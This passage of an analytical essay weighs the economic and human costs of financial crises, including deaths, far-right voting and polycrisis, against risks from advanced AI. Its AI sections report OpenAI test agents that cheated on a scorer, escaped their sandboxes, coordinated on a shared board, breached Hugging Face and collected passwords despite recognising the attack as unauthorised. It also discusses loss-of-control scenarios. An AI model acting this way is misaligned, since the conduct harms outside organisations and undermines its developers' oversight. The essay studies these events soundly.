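| CBO, as reported by GAO | The economy's potential, as estimated in 2012 | Until 2018 | $5.7 trillion |
| Atkinson and colleagues, output | Three growth trends, with and without an oil shock | Until the early 2020s | $6–14 trillion |
| Atkinson and colleagues, spending | Past growth in consumer spending | Permanent | $15–30 trillion |
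| Barnichon and colleagues | Simulation without the financial shock | Treated as permanent | $70,000 per person |

The $70,000 estimated by Barnichon and colleagues is per person, while the $50,000 to $120,000 estimated by Atkinson and colleagues is per household. For roughly 300 million Americans, $70,000 each comes to about $21 trillion, compared with the $6–14 trillion total in the household estimate. Most of the difference arises because Atkinson and colleagues assumed that the economy would catch up, whereas Barnichon and colleagues treated the loss as permanent. The discount rate matters much more when a loss is permanent, and at the 3.5 per cent that Atkinson and colleagues used, the $70,000 would become $100,000.

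The catch-up had not happened by 2017, which counts against the lower estimates. But the CBO attributed much of the shortfall to trends that began before the recession, and if it is right, the crisis cost less than Barnichon and colleagues estimated. Any of these methods is likely to show a loss of at least several trillion dollars. A figure above about $15 trillion is right only if the damage is lasting and the crisis caused it.

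These figures cover only the United States. Atkinson and colleagues calculated that output in the rest of the world had fallen $8.1 trillion short of its trend by 2012, but they left this out of their total because they could not tell how much of it the American crisis had caused.

### Deaths attributed to the crisis

The largest death toll among the poor comes from sub-Saharan Africa, where few banks owned American mortgage securities. The crisis instead reached the region through falling exports, strained government budgets and the prospect of less foreign aid, according to the World Bank's *The Economic Crisis and the Millennium Development Goals* (2009). Africa's economies had grown by more than 5 per cent a year on average from 2000 to 2008, according to *Effects of global financial crisis on funding for health development*, but grew by only 2.8 per cent in 2009.

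*How Many More Infants Are Likely to Die in Africa* (Friedman and Schady, 2009) estimated how many more infants die in such a slowdown. It used surveys in which 264,000 women in 30 countries reported 639,000 births and any deaths that followed. When GDP per person was 1 per cent lower relative to its trend, between 0.34 and 0.62 more infants died per thousand births. Friedman and Schady applied this to each country's growth shortfall, defined as its growth in 2008 minus the growth forecast for 2009. A shortfall of 3 points in a country with a million births a year would mean roughly 1,000 to 1,900 extra deaths. Their estimate for the whole region was 30,000 to 50,000 extra deaths, or 28,000 to 50,000 in the journal version, *How many infants likely died in Africa* (2012).

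These deaths were projected rather than counted, and the method attributes the entire slowdown to the financial crisis, although food and fuel prices had already soared in 2008. Still, the estimate is cautious by the standards of the time. *Another 100m in poverty; 700,000 dead children in Africa* (Green, 2009) reported that in February 2009 the World Bank was predicting 200,000 to 400,000 extra child deaths a year over a wider area. In Friedman and Schady's paper, girls accounted for nearly all the extra deaths. In the deepest downturns, each 1 per cent fall in GDP per person was associated with about two more deaths per thousand girls and no clear change for boys. The paper suggests that families may protect sons first when money runs short.

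*Economic suicides in the Great Recession in Europe and North America* (Reeves, McKee and Stuckler, 2014) estimated that the richer countries it covered had at least 10,000 more suicides than expected, with separate figures of about 7,950 for the European Union, 4,750 for the United States and 240 for Canada. In Europe the rate had been falling before 2007 and then rose by 6.5 per cent in two years. A link to the recession is plausible because unemployed people are about two and a half times as likely to kill themselves as people with jobs, and debt and eviction also damage mental health. But Austria and Sweden had no significant rise, and unemployment explained only a small part of the American pattern.

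Later research has weakened the American figure in particular. *The Recent Rise of Suicide Mortality in the United States* reports that analyses allowing for earlier trends and seasonal patterns found little evidence that the recession raised suicides. The evidence elsewhere is mixed. Of the 37 studies of suicide and the 2008 crisis in the systematic review *Effects of the COVID-19 pandemic and previous pandemics, epidemics and economic crises*, 19 reported a rise across the whole population. In England and Wales the rise was mostly among men aged 35 to 44, and *Suicide and the 2008 economic recession* found that the rate among younger men had probably stopped falling before the crisis began.

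The largest estimate, which is also the weakest, comes from a 2016 *Lancet* study by Mahiben Maruthappu and colleagues. They estimated that the crisis was associated with about 260,000 extra cancer deaths in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Wighton reports in *Global economic crisis linked to over 260,000 additional cancer deaths* that about 160,000 of these were in the European Union. Cancers usually take years to develop, so a recession could raise deaths this quickly only by delaying diagnosis or treatment. Rifat Atun, a co-author, gave that explanation in The Independent's *Global report finds 2008 recession led to spike in cancer deaths*, saying that people who lose their health insurance along with their job may see a doctor too late. Countries with universal health coverage seemed to escape the effect.

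The same article reports that each percentage-point rise in unemployment was associated with 0.37 more cancer deaths per 100,000 people. The OECD had about 1.2 billion people, so a three-point rise lasting three years would correspond to roughly 40,000 extra deaths. Cuts in health spending, delayed effects or something unrelated to the crisis must account for the rest of the reported excess deaths. Medical Xpress' *Global economic downturn linked with at least 260,000 excess cancer deaths* (2016) acknowledges that the researchers could not establish that the crisis caused the deaths. However, unemployment changed before cancer mortality did.

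### Why American mortality fell

Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2025), in *Lives versus Livelihoods*, reached the opposite conclusion for the United States. They divided the country into 741 local labour markets and compared those where the recession was severe with those where it was mild. For every extra percentage point that unemployment rose between 2007 and 2009, an area's age-adjusted death rate fell by 0.5 per cent. Unemployment rose by 4.6 points nationally, which implies a 2.3 per cent fall in mortality. The effect lasted at least ten years, though the later estimates are less precise. About 2.4 million Americans died each year before the recession, so a 2.3 per cent fall is around 55,000 fewer deaths a year.

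Finkelstein and colleagues surveyed more than 300 experts. Half expected the recession to have raised mortality, and only 27 per cent expected the fall that occurred. Mortality seems to have fallen mainly because a weaker economy pollutes less. Cleaner air could explain anywhere from a fifth of the fall to all of it. About three-quarters of the avoided deaths were among people over 65, most of whom had no job to lose but were still exposed to air pollution.

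Both that result and the African one can be true. Schady's World Bank summary, *Infant mortality rates in Africa will increase by 30,000-50,000*, notes that infant deaths fall during downturns in rich countries such as the United States and rise in poor ones. A family in Ohio that loses some income will probably still feed its baby, while a family in rural Malawi may have to go without food or a clinic visit. A recession can also harm the people who lose their jobs while helping a larger number of people around them.

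The conflicting findings on suicide and cancer within the United States are harder to reconcile. Finkelstein and colleagues found that suicides fell more where the recession was worse, and that cancer deaths did not change. Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Their comparison between places cannot detect anything that affected the whole country equally, such as the stock market crash or general gloom. A comparison of the years before and after 2007 can detect national effects, but it also includes every other change that happened at about the same time. If the crisis made Americans everywhere more desperate, both sets of results could be right. However, the larger fall in suicides in the places that lost the most jobs is evidence against the claim that unemployment caused the deaths.

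The 10,000 suicides and 260,000 cancer deaths should therefore not be added to a total as if they had been counted. The African estimate deserves more weight because it rests on hundreds of thousands of births and because poverty clearly endangers infants. Finance should not get credit for the American lives saved, since a government could clean the air without causing a recession.

Death counts also leave out most of the suffering. In Greece, the share of people who had had major depression in the previous month rose from 3.3 per cent in 2008 to 12.3 per cent in 2013, according to *Austerity and health*. Americans who graduate into a severe recession earn less over their lifetimes, and 15 to 20 years after the 1982 recession, people who lost their jobs in it were still earning 20 per cent less than their peers.

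### Ordinary years

Finance also has costs outside crises, and fees are the easiest to see. If you invest $10,000 for 40 years at 5 per cent, you end up with about $70,400. If a manager takes 1 per cent a year, you end up with about $48,000, almost a third less. For you, the fee is worth paying only if the manager's advice earns it back. But the money you lose goes to the manager, so the fee wastes society's resources only to the extent that the manager's work was useless.

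The same reasoning applies to talent. When a gifted physicist helps a trading firm react a millisecond sooner than its rivals, most of the firm's gain is another trader's loss, and society loses the work the physicist would otherwise have done. That work could be worth a lot, but measuring its total value would require knowing what thousands of people would have done in other careers, and how well.

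Finance also has very large benefits, which have to be weighed against the harm from crises. Credit lets a couple buy a home while their children are young, instead of after 30 years of saving, and lets a company build a factory before it has sold anything. Insurance lets people pay a small, predictable amount to avoid a ruinous loss. If each of 1,000 houses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year and would cost $300,000 to rebuild, the owners can cover the expected loss for about $300 each, plus the insurer's costs. Credit can matter even more to the poor. Friedman and Schady thought that families' inability to borrow might help explain why deep downturns kill more infants than mild ones.

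The cost of the crisis is evidence of these benefits. Output fell so far in 2008 partly because businesses could not get the loans they normally relied on, and the growth trends economists used to measure the loss came from an economy with banks. It therefore makes sense to compare the financial system with a safer one, since hardly anyone proposes to have none. But more finance isn't necessarily better. Barnichon and colleagues found that a sudden tightening of credit does a lot of damage while a loosening does very little good, so a lending boom may add much less to the economy than the bust takes away.

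### Who was responsible

GAO lists several likely causes. Firms made imprudent decisions because they expected house prices to keep rising, and rating agencies used bad models. Regulators left loopholes in the capital rules that let firms take on too much risk. Governments encouraged lending to riskier borrowers to raise home ownership, and low interest rates made borrowing cheap. Atkinson and colleagues give a similar list.

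These causes worked together, so nobody can assign each a percentage of the cost. If either bankers or regulators had insisted on more capital, the same fall in house prices would have done less harm. This comparison counts both as financial-system actors, so how blame is divided between them doesn't change the total for finance. Its definition excludes the housing policies of elected politicians and the families who borrowed more than they could repay. Regulating one group can also move the danger to another. GAO notes that before this crisis, as before earlier ones, leverage built up in firms that regulators watched less closely.

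Governments had more control over what happened after the crash. Atkinson and colleagues judge that emergency spending and lending may have prevented a full depression. How much ordinary people suffered depended heavily on where they lived. Reeves, McKee and Stuckler point out that Sweden's suicide rate fell during a surge in unemployment in the early 1990s, and they credit programmes that help people back into work with weakening the link between unemployment and suicide. If they are right, some of the deaths after 2008 resulted from choices governments made after the banks had failed.

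## Whether a financial collapse could become a civilisational catastrophe

The Great Depression is the best guide to how bad a financial crisis can get. American output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933 and did not regain its old level until about 1936, and unemployment stayed high until the war. Germany suffered about as badly. *Financial crises and political radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2021) reports that its industrial output fell by 40 per cent and its exports by more than 60 per cent. By 1933 six million Germans, a third of the workforce, had no job. Output was already falling when the German banks failed in July 1931, so the banks did not cause all of this, but more than 80 per cent of the fall in durable goods production came after the banking crisis began.

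Even so, both countries' populations kept growing throughout the decade. A global catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would differ in kind from a financial crash because of what a crash destroys.

### Lost claims and lost ovens

A financial asset is a claim on somebody else. Suppose a baker buys $100 of flour from a farmer on credit and then defaults. The farmer is $100 poorer and the baker is $100 richer, but the village still has its oven, its fields and its baker. If the oven burns down or the baker dies, the village has to build another oven or train another baker before anyone eats bread again.

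The default still does harm, because the farmer may now refuse to sell flour on credit to anyone, and the flour may rot while people go hungry. But people can repair trust and contracts much faster than they can replace a generation of engineers. In 1931 the German government closed the banks for three weeks. A year later it merged Danatbank, the bank at the centre of the crisis, with Dresdner Bank, which had also failed. The government at first held 75 per cent of the merged bank's shares.

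The distinction isn't perfect, because idle machines rust, unemployed people lose skills, and a slump can kill infants in poor countries, as the projections for Africa in 2009 suggest. But a crash could kill a tenth of humanity by itself only if food stopped reaching people for months while governments did nothing. Governments have fed whole populations by rationing in wartime, when markets were barely working. A worldwide crash could kill a great many people where the state is too weak to do that, but it is hard to see how it could end civilisation directly. The more serious worry is how frightened and angry people might respond to the crash.

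### Finance as an existential risk factor

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls something an existential risk factor if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely, whether or not it could cause one itself. The idea comes from public health, where researchers can ask how much disease would disappear if nobody smoked, even though smoking is not itself a disease.

Ord's main example is war between great powers. He puts the total existential risk this century at about 1 in 6, and thinks it might be as much as a tenth lower, or about 1.7 percentage points, if there were no prospect of such a war. These figures are his judgments, not measurements, but the same calculation can be done for finance. Suppose that financial crises account for a tenth of the risk that comes from great-power war. Preventing them would then cut existential risk by about 0.17 percentage points,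 or 1 in 600, which is a lot for something that cannot itself kill everyone. There is no evidence for that tenth, however, so the case depends on how well supported each link is from crisis to extremism to war.

Ord also lists global economic stagnation among the stresses likely to be risk factors, and crashes bring stagnation. This route to catastrophe is less convincing because slow growth, though it leaves less money for safety, may also delay dangerous technologies. Ord has said he doesn't know whether a little more growth would be good or bad on balance.

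### The failure of Danatbank

The Nazi Party won 2.8 per cent of the German vote in 1928, 18.3 per cent in September 1930 and 37.4 per cent in July 1932. Germany's banking crisis came between the 1930 and 1932 elections. Danatbank, the country's second-largest bank, had lent the equivalent of 80 per cent of its capital to Nordwolle, a textile firm whose managers had hidden losses in a Dutch shell company. Nordwolle went bankrupt in June 1931, and Danatbank failed in July.

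Doerr and colleagues asked whether places that depended on Danatbank turned to the Nazis more than others did. They studied 209 towns and cities, and counted one as exposed if it had a Danatbank branch or if companies connected to the bank held an above-average share of local company assets. They had no records of individual loans, so they identified a company's bank by which one paid out its dividends. Nearly half of the 209 were exposed.

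Between September 1930 and July 1932, the Nazi share of the vote rose by 17.2 points in the average city. It rose by 2.9 points more in exposed cities than elsewhere, after allowing for region, population and the shares of blue-collar workers, Protestants and Jews. There was no such difference in earlier elections, so these cities were probably not already drifting towards the Nazis. The average city's income fell by 14.4 per cent between 1928 and 1934, and the fall was 7.8 points larger in exposed cities than in the rest.

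Yet lost income explains at most about a tenth of the extra Nazi vote. Dresdner Bank's failure hurt local incomes about as much as Danatbank's but had no measurable effect on voting. One likely reason is that Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi newspapers blamed him personally for the crisis. Dresdner Bank also had Jews in senior positions, but the press paid them far less attention. Where anti-Semitic parties had won votes before 1914, exposure to Danatbank added 6 points to the Nazi gain, compared with 1.9 points elsewhere. The pattern was similar in cities with a history of pogroms, some of them medieval.

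This is good evidence that a bank failure can win votes for extremists, especially when they have a scapegoat, but weaker evidence that the banks put Hitler in power. Fewer than half the cities were exposed, so the extra 2.9 points amount to about 1.3 points in the average city, less than a tenth of what the Nazis gained. Without those votes they would still have been the largest party. The crisis may have won them votes in every city, exposed or not, but a comparison between cities cannot detect that, as Doerr and colleagues acknowledge. The party's first breakthrough also came before Danatbank failed, and its vote had begun to fall by November 1932, two months before President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor.

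### Elections in twenty countries

Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015), in *Going to Extremes*, tested whether Germany was typical by comparing the results of 827 elections in 20 rich countries from 1870 to 2014 with the dates of 103 banking crises. Far-right parties, which they classified only from 1919 onwards, won on average about 6 per cent of the vote in the five years before a crisis and about 10 per cent in the five years after. After allowing for growth and inflation, they estimated a typical rise of about 30 per cent, enough to take a party from 10 per cent of the vote to 13. The far left made no similar gain. Street protests rose from about 1.2 incidents a year to almost 3.

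Any hardship might have this effect, so they also looked at recessions without a banking crisis, and separately at the deepest of those recessions. The table gives their estimates of the change in the far-right vote five years after a downturn began. The numbers are logarithmic changes multiplied by 100, which somewhat understate the percentage rise.

| Period | Recession with a financial crisis | Ordinary recession | Deep slump without a financial crisis |
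|---|---|---|---|
| 1919–1938 | 38 | 22 | 26 |
| 1950–2014 | 36 | 9 | 29 |
| Both | 33 | 8 | 12 |

Since 1950, financial crises have clearly helped the far right more than ordinary recessions have. When the interwar and post-1950 periods are combined, financial crises also helped it more than deep slumps did for the first four years, but by the fifth year no difference between the two is statistically reliable. Between the wars, even ordinary recessions helped the far right a good deal. This makes the political effects of bank failures hardest to separate from those of general hardship in the 1930s, the decade that makes people fear this route to catastrophe.

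The effect also fades. Funke and colleagues could no longer distinguish it from zero after the eighth year, and most of their other political measures returned to normal within ten years. Since the Second World War, the gains have gone mainly to populist parties such as UKIP in Britain and the Party for Freedom in the Netherlands, rather than to movements that wanted to abolish elections.

### From votes to war

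Neither study tests whether financial crises lead to war. Doerr and colleagues write that the Nazis' rise ultimately led to the Second World War. Few historians would dispute this, but it is only one case. The United States went through a comparable slump and elected Franklin Roosevelt. Far-right parties also gained support in Belgium, Denmark and Switzerland in the 1930s without taking over the government. After 2008, far-right parties more than doubled their vote in several rich countries, which have not gone to war with one another. A crisis seems to lead to war only when there are other strong causes, such as a weak constitution or resentment over a lost war.

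Sometimes politics causes the financial crisis. Some economic historians think that the German government's attempt to renegotiate its war reparations frightened foreigners into withdrawing their money in 1931. If they are right, the conflict over reparations came before the bank failures and helped to cause them, so sounder banks would not have removed that conflict.

The Second World War, the deadliest war in history, followed the worst financial crisis on record. It killed more than 60 million people, or roughly 3 per cent of the world's population, which is well short of a tenth. But nobody had nuclear weapons until the last weeks of the war. A similar sequence of events today could end much worse, and we cannot judge from the past how likely that is.

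### When several systems fail together

The discussion so far has assumed that only the financial system is in trouble. Researchers who study "polycrisis" doubt that this assumption is safe. The complexity theorists Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word in the 1990s. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) use it in *Global polycrisis* for crises in several global systems that are causally entangled and do more harm together than they would separately. They describe three ways this can happen. One strain can weaken several systems at once, as an ageing population burdens both hospitals and public finances. A crisis in one system can set off a crisis in another. Or two crises can keep making each other worse.

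Their example of the third starts with economic turmoil, which creates grievances that help populist leaders win power. The leaders blame foreigners and cut economic ties with other countries, which deepens the turmoil and gives them more grievances to exploit. Lawrence and colleagues think this has already happened in countries including Venezuela and Turkey. They fear it could also weaken cooperation on climate change, drive more people to migrate and end in widespread violence, although they call these feedbacks "certainly not inevitable".

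The events of 1931 support part of their argument. Austria's Creditanstalt failed in May, which made investors nervous about German banks. Germany's central bank was short of reserves and committed to the gold standard, so it could do little to save Danatbank. Foreign help might have been enough, but France and Germany were quarrelling over reparations and a proposed customs union with Austria. In 2008, by contrast, central banks could lend enormous sums. A crash that coincided with a war or a long power cut might again leave the rescuers unable to act. AI could also gradually weaken the institutions that would have to respond.

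Drawing an arrow from one crisis to another is much easier than estimating how strong the connection is. On a diagram, the arrow from economic turmoil to authoritarian rule looks the same whether the chance is 1 in 2 or 1 in 200. Connections also absorb shocks, since a country whose harvest fails can buy food from one whose harvest didn't. Lawrence and colleagues accept that one crisis can occasionally dampen another, but they give no probabilities, so their work is more useful for understanding how a collapse might happen than for judging whether to expect one.

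Sceptics can reply that modern economies have recovered from every financial crisis so far. This is good evidence against a large risk of permanent ruin, but only weak evidence against a small one. If each of the 103 crises in Funke and colleagues' data had carried a 3 per cent chance of ruining the country for good, the chance of getting through all of them would have been only about 4 per cent. With a 1 per cent risk each time, it would have been better than one in three.

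The record is weaker evidence than even that suggests. Crises come in clusters, as in 1931 and 2008, so these were not 103 independent tests. The 20 countries are also in the data because they are rich today, so any country that a crisis had permanently ruined would be missing. Economic recovery is also a weak test of whether a country escaped catastrophe, since Germany's economy had recovered by the late 1930s under a government that was preparing for war.

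## Whether advanced AI is still a speculative threat

Putting finance ahead of AI also requires the second premise, that harm from advanced AI is speculative. People who call a danger speculative may mean that it has never happened, that nobody agrees how it would happen, or that there are no past cases for estimating its probability. One of these can be true without the others. No asteroid has destroyed a large city, but scientists agree on how one could, and they can estimate the chance from craters and from the asteroids they track. Doctors in the 1840s could count the deaths from childbed fever but did not agree on the cause.

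The cases that matter for advanced AI fall somewhere between AI-assisted fraud, which is speculative in none of the three ways, and a financial crash that ended civilisation, which would be speculative in all three.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running code or opening a web page. Developers test agents in sandboxes, virtual computers that are supposed to be cut off from everything else. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, using weaker safeguards than in its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found flaws in an internal service for installing software, used them to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets,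 although nobody had told them to.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control such systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another but had found a shared message board. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

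The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Within hours some agents had worked out how to generate the answers, but their written reasoning shows they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the effort gained them nothing.

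The damage was modest. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied a limited amount of private data and obtained passwords. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. But the agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task, and one continued after calling it "arguably unauthorized".

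Before targeting Hugging Face, the agents had taken control of a customer's application on Modal, another cloud service. Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported.

So AI has now acted against its developer's wishes in the real world. Whether these agents count as advanced AI is debatable, since they matched skilled people at hacking, which is only one kind of intellectual work. They killed nobody, and they didn't try to take over anything larger than some computer networks. OpenAI also didn't fully lose control, because it could shut the agents down once it noticed them on 19 July, eight days after they first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

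Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and passwords because these might be useful to the group. This looks like the instrumental convergence that Stross saw in companies, so it supports that older theory. However, the agents were in a hacking test, where access is the obvious thing to seek, and an agent booking flights might not do the same.

The evidence is good but incomplete. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they spent only six days at OpenAI and did not examine the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI attributes the behavior to training that had rewarded similar cheating. To test such explanations, METR wants independent investigators to be able to rerun the models and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause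 investigations*.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators called the breach "a major warning shot" that might be the last. It could also be read as an ordinary security failure, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

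The breach should change your mind only to the extent that it was more likely on one view than on the other. Suppose you thought there was a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI will prove uncontrollable, and that a breach like this was 90 per cent likely if it will, but 50 per cent likely if better engineering would be enough to control it. The breach should then raise your estimate from 10 per cent to about 17 per cent. If you thought careless companies were bound to have such a breach either way, your estimate should stay the same.

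### How AI might kill very large numbers of people

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) describes how AI could lead to catastrophe without rebelling. He imagines a doomsday cult asking an AI far more capable than any scientist to help it start a pandemic. One real doomsday cult, Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, recruited more than 10,000 people, many of them educated, tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons, and killed dozens. Nielsen worries that AI would supply the competence such groups have lacked. A developer can train its AI to refuse, but he reports that retraining one openly available model to be far more helpful with dangerous biology cost only a few hundred dollars.

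Nielsen thinks the best reply is that societies adapt. Governments can control laboratory equipment, police can watch for cults, and defenders will have AI too. He accepts that adaptation has worked for thousands of inventions and will work for AI in the short term, but he doubts it would work if the danger grew faster than institutions could respond. Neither he nor anyone else knows whether any cheap technology could kill nearly everyone.

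The better-known route is loss of control. In the July breach, agents evaded restrictions and cooperated without permission, which makes the first step easier to believe. But to cause mass death, an AI would also have to keep its computers running while people tried to switch them off, and have some means of killing on a huge scale. Nobody has shown that current systems can do either in the real world.

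*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction, because people are widely scattered and some depend little on modern infrastructure. If a plague killed 99 per cent of humanity, about 80 million people would survive. It is therefore easier to describe how AI could cause a global catastrophe than how it could cause extinction, which also requires explaining what would happen to the survivors.

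### The case for an intelligence explosion

Both routes depend on AI becoming much more capable than it is now, perhaps too quickly for anyone to adapt. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good predicted that this would happen through an "intelligence explosion", the runaway self-improvement that Chiang doubts. The most prominent recent case for taking this seriously is *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published in September 2026. Its 22 authors include Hinton, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and OpenAI's chief scientist.

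Anthropic reports that in August 2026 its AI systems did 26 per cent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. A few thousand people work on the most advanced AI, but a company could run millions of copies of an AI researcher. If those copies built a better AI researcher, the company could replace them all with it.

Whether this speeds up or peters out depends on the returns to research effort, written *r*. Roughly speaking, if the total amount of research ever done doubles, the software improves by *r* doublings. When AI does all the research, better software also means a larger research workforce. A simple model then gives three kinds of result:

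- If *r* is 1, each doubling takes as long as the last, so growth is steady.
- If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes about a fifth less time than the one before. After ten doublings, progress is ten times as fast. If the first took four months, all ten would take about a year and a half.
- If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about a fifth longer than the one before, and progress slows.

*“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report by 董, gives the paper's central estimates of *r* as about 1.2 to 1.9, based on historical data from three areas of AI research. If AI research became fully automated and returns stayed at that level, progress could become ten times as fast in about a year and a half. This result is sensitive to *r*. In the simple model, reaching that speed takes about twenty doublings instead of ten if *r* is 1.2.

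The argument depends mostly on the two conditions. Researchers need computer chips for their experiments, and a million AI researchers may spend much of their time waiting for them. A few tasks that resist automation could also slow overall progress. If a tenth of the work cannot go any faster, overall progress can become at most ten times as fast, even if the rest takes no time. The paper argues that the feedback could overcome these bottlenecks, but it calls its evidence preliminary.

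The evidence that the process has begun is also weak. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26 per cent figure. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes programs that can already test and adopt changes to themselves, but notes that they do not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

Even a real intelligence explosion would not be a disaster in itself, since it would also bring AI's benefits sooner. But *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports a concern that there would be much less time to test each system or pass a law, along with a call for governments to prepare now.

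### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect more gradual change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they use "normal" to include technologies that transform the world, as electricity did. That transformation took decades, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their staff before they gained much from electricity. They think AI will spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes could do serious harm, as in hospitals, which won't let a program prescribe drugs just because it did well in an examination.

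"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that slow adoption makes an AI takeover less likely. An AI would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with a power station, and one that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to kill everyone would probably have failed much earlier. The paper distinguishes intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world, and argues that people can limit an AI's power however intelligent it is. It calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues the wrong goal with disastrous results, a speculative risk because nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero. It favors protections that don't depend on the AI's goals, such as restricted access and human monitoring.

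The July breach partly supports their argument, since ordinary engineering measures such as separate sandboxes and faster monitoring might have prevented it. But the argument also assumes that companies will keep a new system away from anything important until they have reason to trust it, and OpenAI's agents reached other people's servers during the very tests that were supposed to show whether the agents were safe.

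Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the disagreement in a November 2025 article written jointly with contributors to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI might take over within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a much stronger general AI, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They now disagree mostly about whether that is about to happen.

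Both sides can explain the same facts. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that some observers see AI-assisted research as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others compare it to the change from paper to spreadsheets. Leading AI researchers are also divided. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 of them, found that those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies. University researchers may be less caught up in the excitement, or they may not have seen the newest systems.

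### Estimates without a base rate

Unlike bank failures, AI catastrophes have no historical record from which to calculate a probability, so any estimate is a judgment. Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance over the same period above 10 per cent.

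Surveys are more informative than individual opinions, but they measure what people believe rather than how often events happen. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict rare events, ran a four-month tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about world affairs. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes new questions the institute put to a standing panel in 2026. The research group AI Impacts has instead surveyed published AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers 2,778 of them gave in 2023.

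AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* quotes figures from an unnamed survey of December 2024, which is probably the same one. Half the researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 10 per cent or more, a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more, and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or less. They gave these answers before the events of 2026.

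| Survey | Who answered | Question | Median answer (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters; AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38; 3 |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters; AI experts | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13; 12 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5 |
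| Quoted by Hanania, 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | 10 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Experts | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2 if AI progress is slow; 10 if rapid |

Some of these differences arise because the questions differed. The researchers' surveys would count a permanent dictatorship run by machines as disempowerment, but the tournament would count it only if it also killed people. The 2026 answers are also conditional on how fast AI progresses. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. You can therefore infer little about the overall risk from the panel's 10 per cent unless you also know how likely rapid progress is.

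The same panel thought smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70 per cent, and the general public 35 per cent.

### Why the estimates differ, and what they are worth

The groups also reason differently. Superforecasters tend to start from how often something has happened before, and predictions of the end of the world have always been wrong. AI experts are more likely to start from how a disaster might happen. Career choices also affect the estimates, because people who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to work on preventing it. In an early 2026 survey of 59 people at a meeting on existential risk, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per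 cent. Researchers who build AI may give lower estimates, since few people devote their careers to a technology they think is hopeless or deadly.

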